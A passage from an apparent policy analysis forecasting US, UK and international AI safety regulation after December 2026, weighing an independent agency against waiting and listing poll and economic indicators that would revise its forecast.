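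The strongest case against this option is Culpepper's Dutch committee. An institution that works without public attention also escapes scrutiny, and AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does. Karpf (2026) raises the same problem with Amodei's proposals in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the AI industry should police itself and pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. An agency would need inspectors with access to the companies, enforceable penalties, and board members with no stake in the industry. If it were funded by fees from the companies it regulates, an AI crash could also cut its income.

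Creating such an agency also requires a law, so this option still needs one policy window. But Congress would have less to agree on during that window, because it would have to settle who decides and could leave many of the technical decisions until later.

### Waiting for better knowledge

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which safety tests work or which dangers will come first. Rules written for today's models could burden companies for years without making anyone safer. The European Union has agreed to postpone parts of its AI Act, which suggests that acting early has drawbacks too. Critics of early regulation add that governments rarely undo a bad framework, and that an incompetent regulator could do more harm than light rules.

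Waiting only makes sense if knowledge improves while there is still an opportunity to act. If the forecast is right, a recession or crash would shrink that opportunity for years. AI companies also hold much of the missing knowledge and have little reason to share it unless a law makes them. Regulators would therefore learn more from requiring incident reports than from waiting. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a thousand can reasonably prefer to wait, but that preference is much harder to defend at one in ten.

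Waiting is more reasonable for some measures than for others. Congress could require reports and outside audits now, postpone limits on the speed of development until regulators have learned more, and set a date to review both.

### The calendar after December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The 120th Congress convenes, with Democrats in control of both chambers |
| 2027 | Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies |
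| November 23, 2027 | One year after the UN secretary-general called for a global AI framework within a year |
| November 27–28, 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester |
| November 2028 | American presidential election |
| January 2029 | President Trump's term ends |

Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterms (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*), but they will need 60 votes for most bills in the Senate and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Bills from the old Congress expire in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The presidential campaign will start to take members' time by the end of 2027, which leaves about a year. House and Senate negotiators needed forty meetings over several months to reconcile their versions of the Clean Water Act, so a bill that members start writing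 in the summer would probably be too late.

State governments may move faster. Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) predicts tougher state rules for AI companies and data center developers even if Trump blocks federal ones. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, many of them data center hot spots. Most of the political pressure there concerns electricity and water, but because of it, safety advocates would lose more from a federal law that overrides state rules than they would have in June.

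Amodei has proposed the most detailed plan of any head of a leading AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and a deliberate pace for the whole industry. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself.

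Different principles suit different options. The FRONTIER Act already covers risk assessments and audits, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence backed steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so Congress could plausibly pass all three in 2027. Speed limits would cost companies far more and would be the easiest to attack in a recession. Advocates would do better to finish drafting them now and wait for a good opportunity to introduce them.

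Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the British government will seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

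A common standard would weaken the argument that rules give foreign rivals an advantage. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and the United States refused to sign the much vaguer Paris statement in 2025. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and has found another reason to delay them. If a recession reached Britain before the Manchester summit, ministers might have neither an agreement nor a bill. Introducing a domestic bill early in 2027 and adjusting it after the summit would avoid that. Parliament's work on the Climate Change Act before the banks collapsed helped it finish the Act during the financial crisis.

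UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a similar deadline on November 23, 2026, when he called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That deadline falls four days before the Manchester summit, whose dates come from the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Guterres cannot force countries to agree, but on fixed dates like these leaders have to say something about AI, even if a war or a recession has taken it off the front pages.

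The FRONTIER Act and the Manchester Compact both include incident reporting, and Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. Incident reporting is cheap and hard to portray as a threat to jobs, and each published report would give journalists a new event to cover. Of the measures now proposed, it has the best chance of both passing before a recession and keeping public attention on AI safety during one. Hundreds of minor reports could bore the public, so a law should require companies to rank them by severity.

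### What would change the forecast

The forecast should change if the figures below cross their thresholds. Most of the polling thresholds require a large or repeated change, to allow for sampling error.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Threshold | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | – | Up two points within a year | Use the recession column, or the job-loss column if most voters blame AI |
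| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 38% | Below 32% in two polls in a row, with no recession or crash | Treat the public as tiring of the subject, and expect smaller revivals |
| Support for independent safety standards, asked with a warning about job losses | Not asked | Below 60% | Double the expected fall in policy support in a recession |
| Technology as the most important problem (Gallup) | 1% | 5% or more for three months | Treat AI as noisy politics, and raise the chance of a strong law |
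| Gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast (AP-NORC) | About 25 points | 40 points | Expect any fall among Republicans to last a decade, and cut the chance of a law by half |
| Congressional staffers who put AI among voters' top three issues (Punchbowl News) | 6% | 20% | Raise the chance of a law by about 10 points |
| Investment in information-processing equipment | Growing 37.4% a year | Falls two quarters in a row | Use the AI crash column |
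| News coverage after an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in | Summer 2026 level | Less than half, while coverage of terrorism holds steady | Cut the expected rise after an incident by half |
| Progress of a binding federal bill | Bills in committee | A chamber passes one by July 2027 | Raise the chance of a law from 25% to about 45% |
| The same | Bills in committee | No committee approves one by the end of 2027 | Lower the chance to about 10% before 2029, unless there is a serious incident |

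Pollsters don't yet ask the question about safety standards and job losses, though it would be the cheapest to add. The answers would show how much of the 86% depends on people not having thought about their own jobs, and would be most useful if pollsters collected them before unemployment rose.
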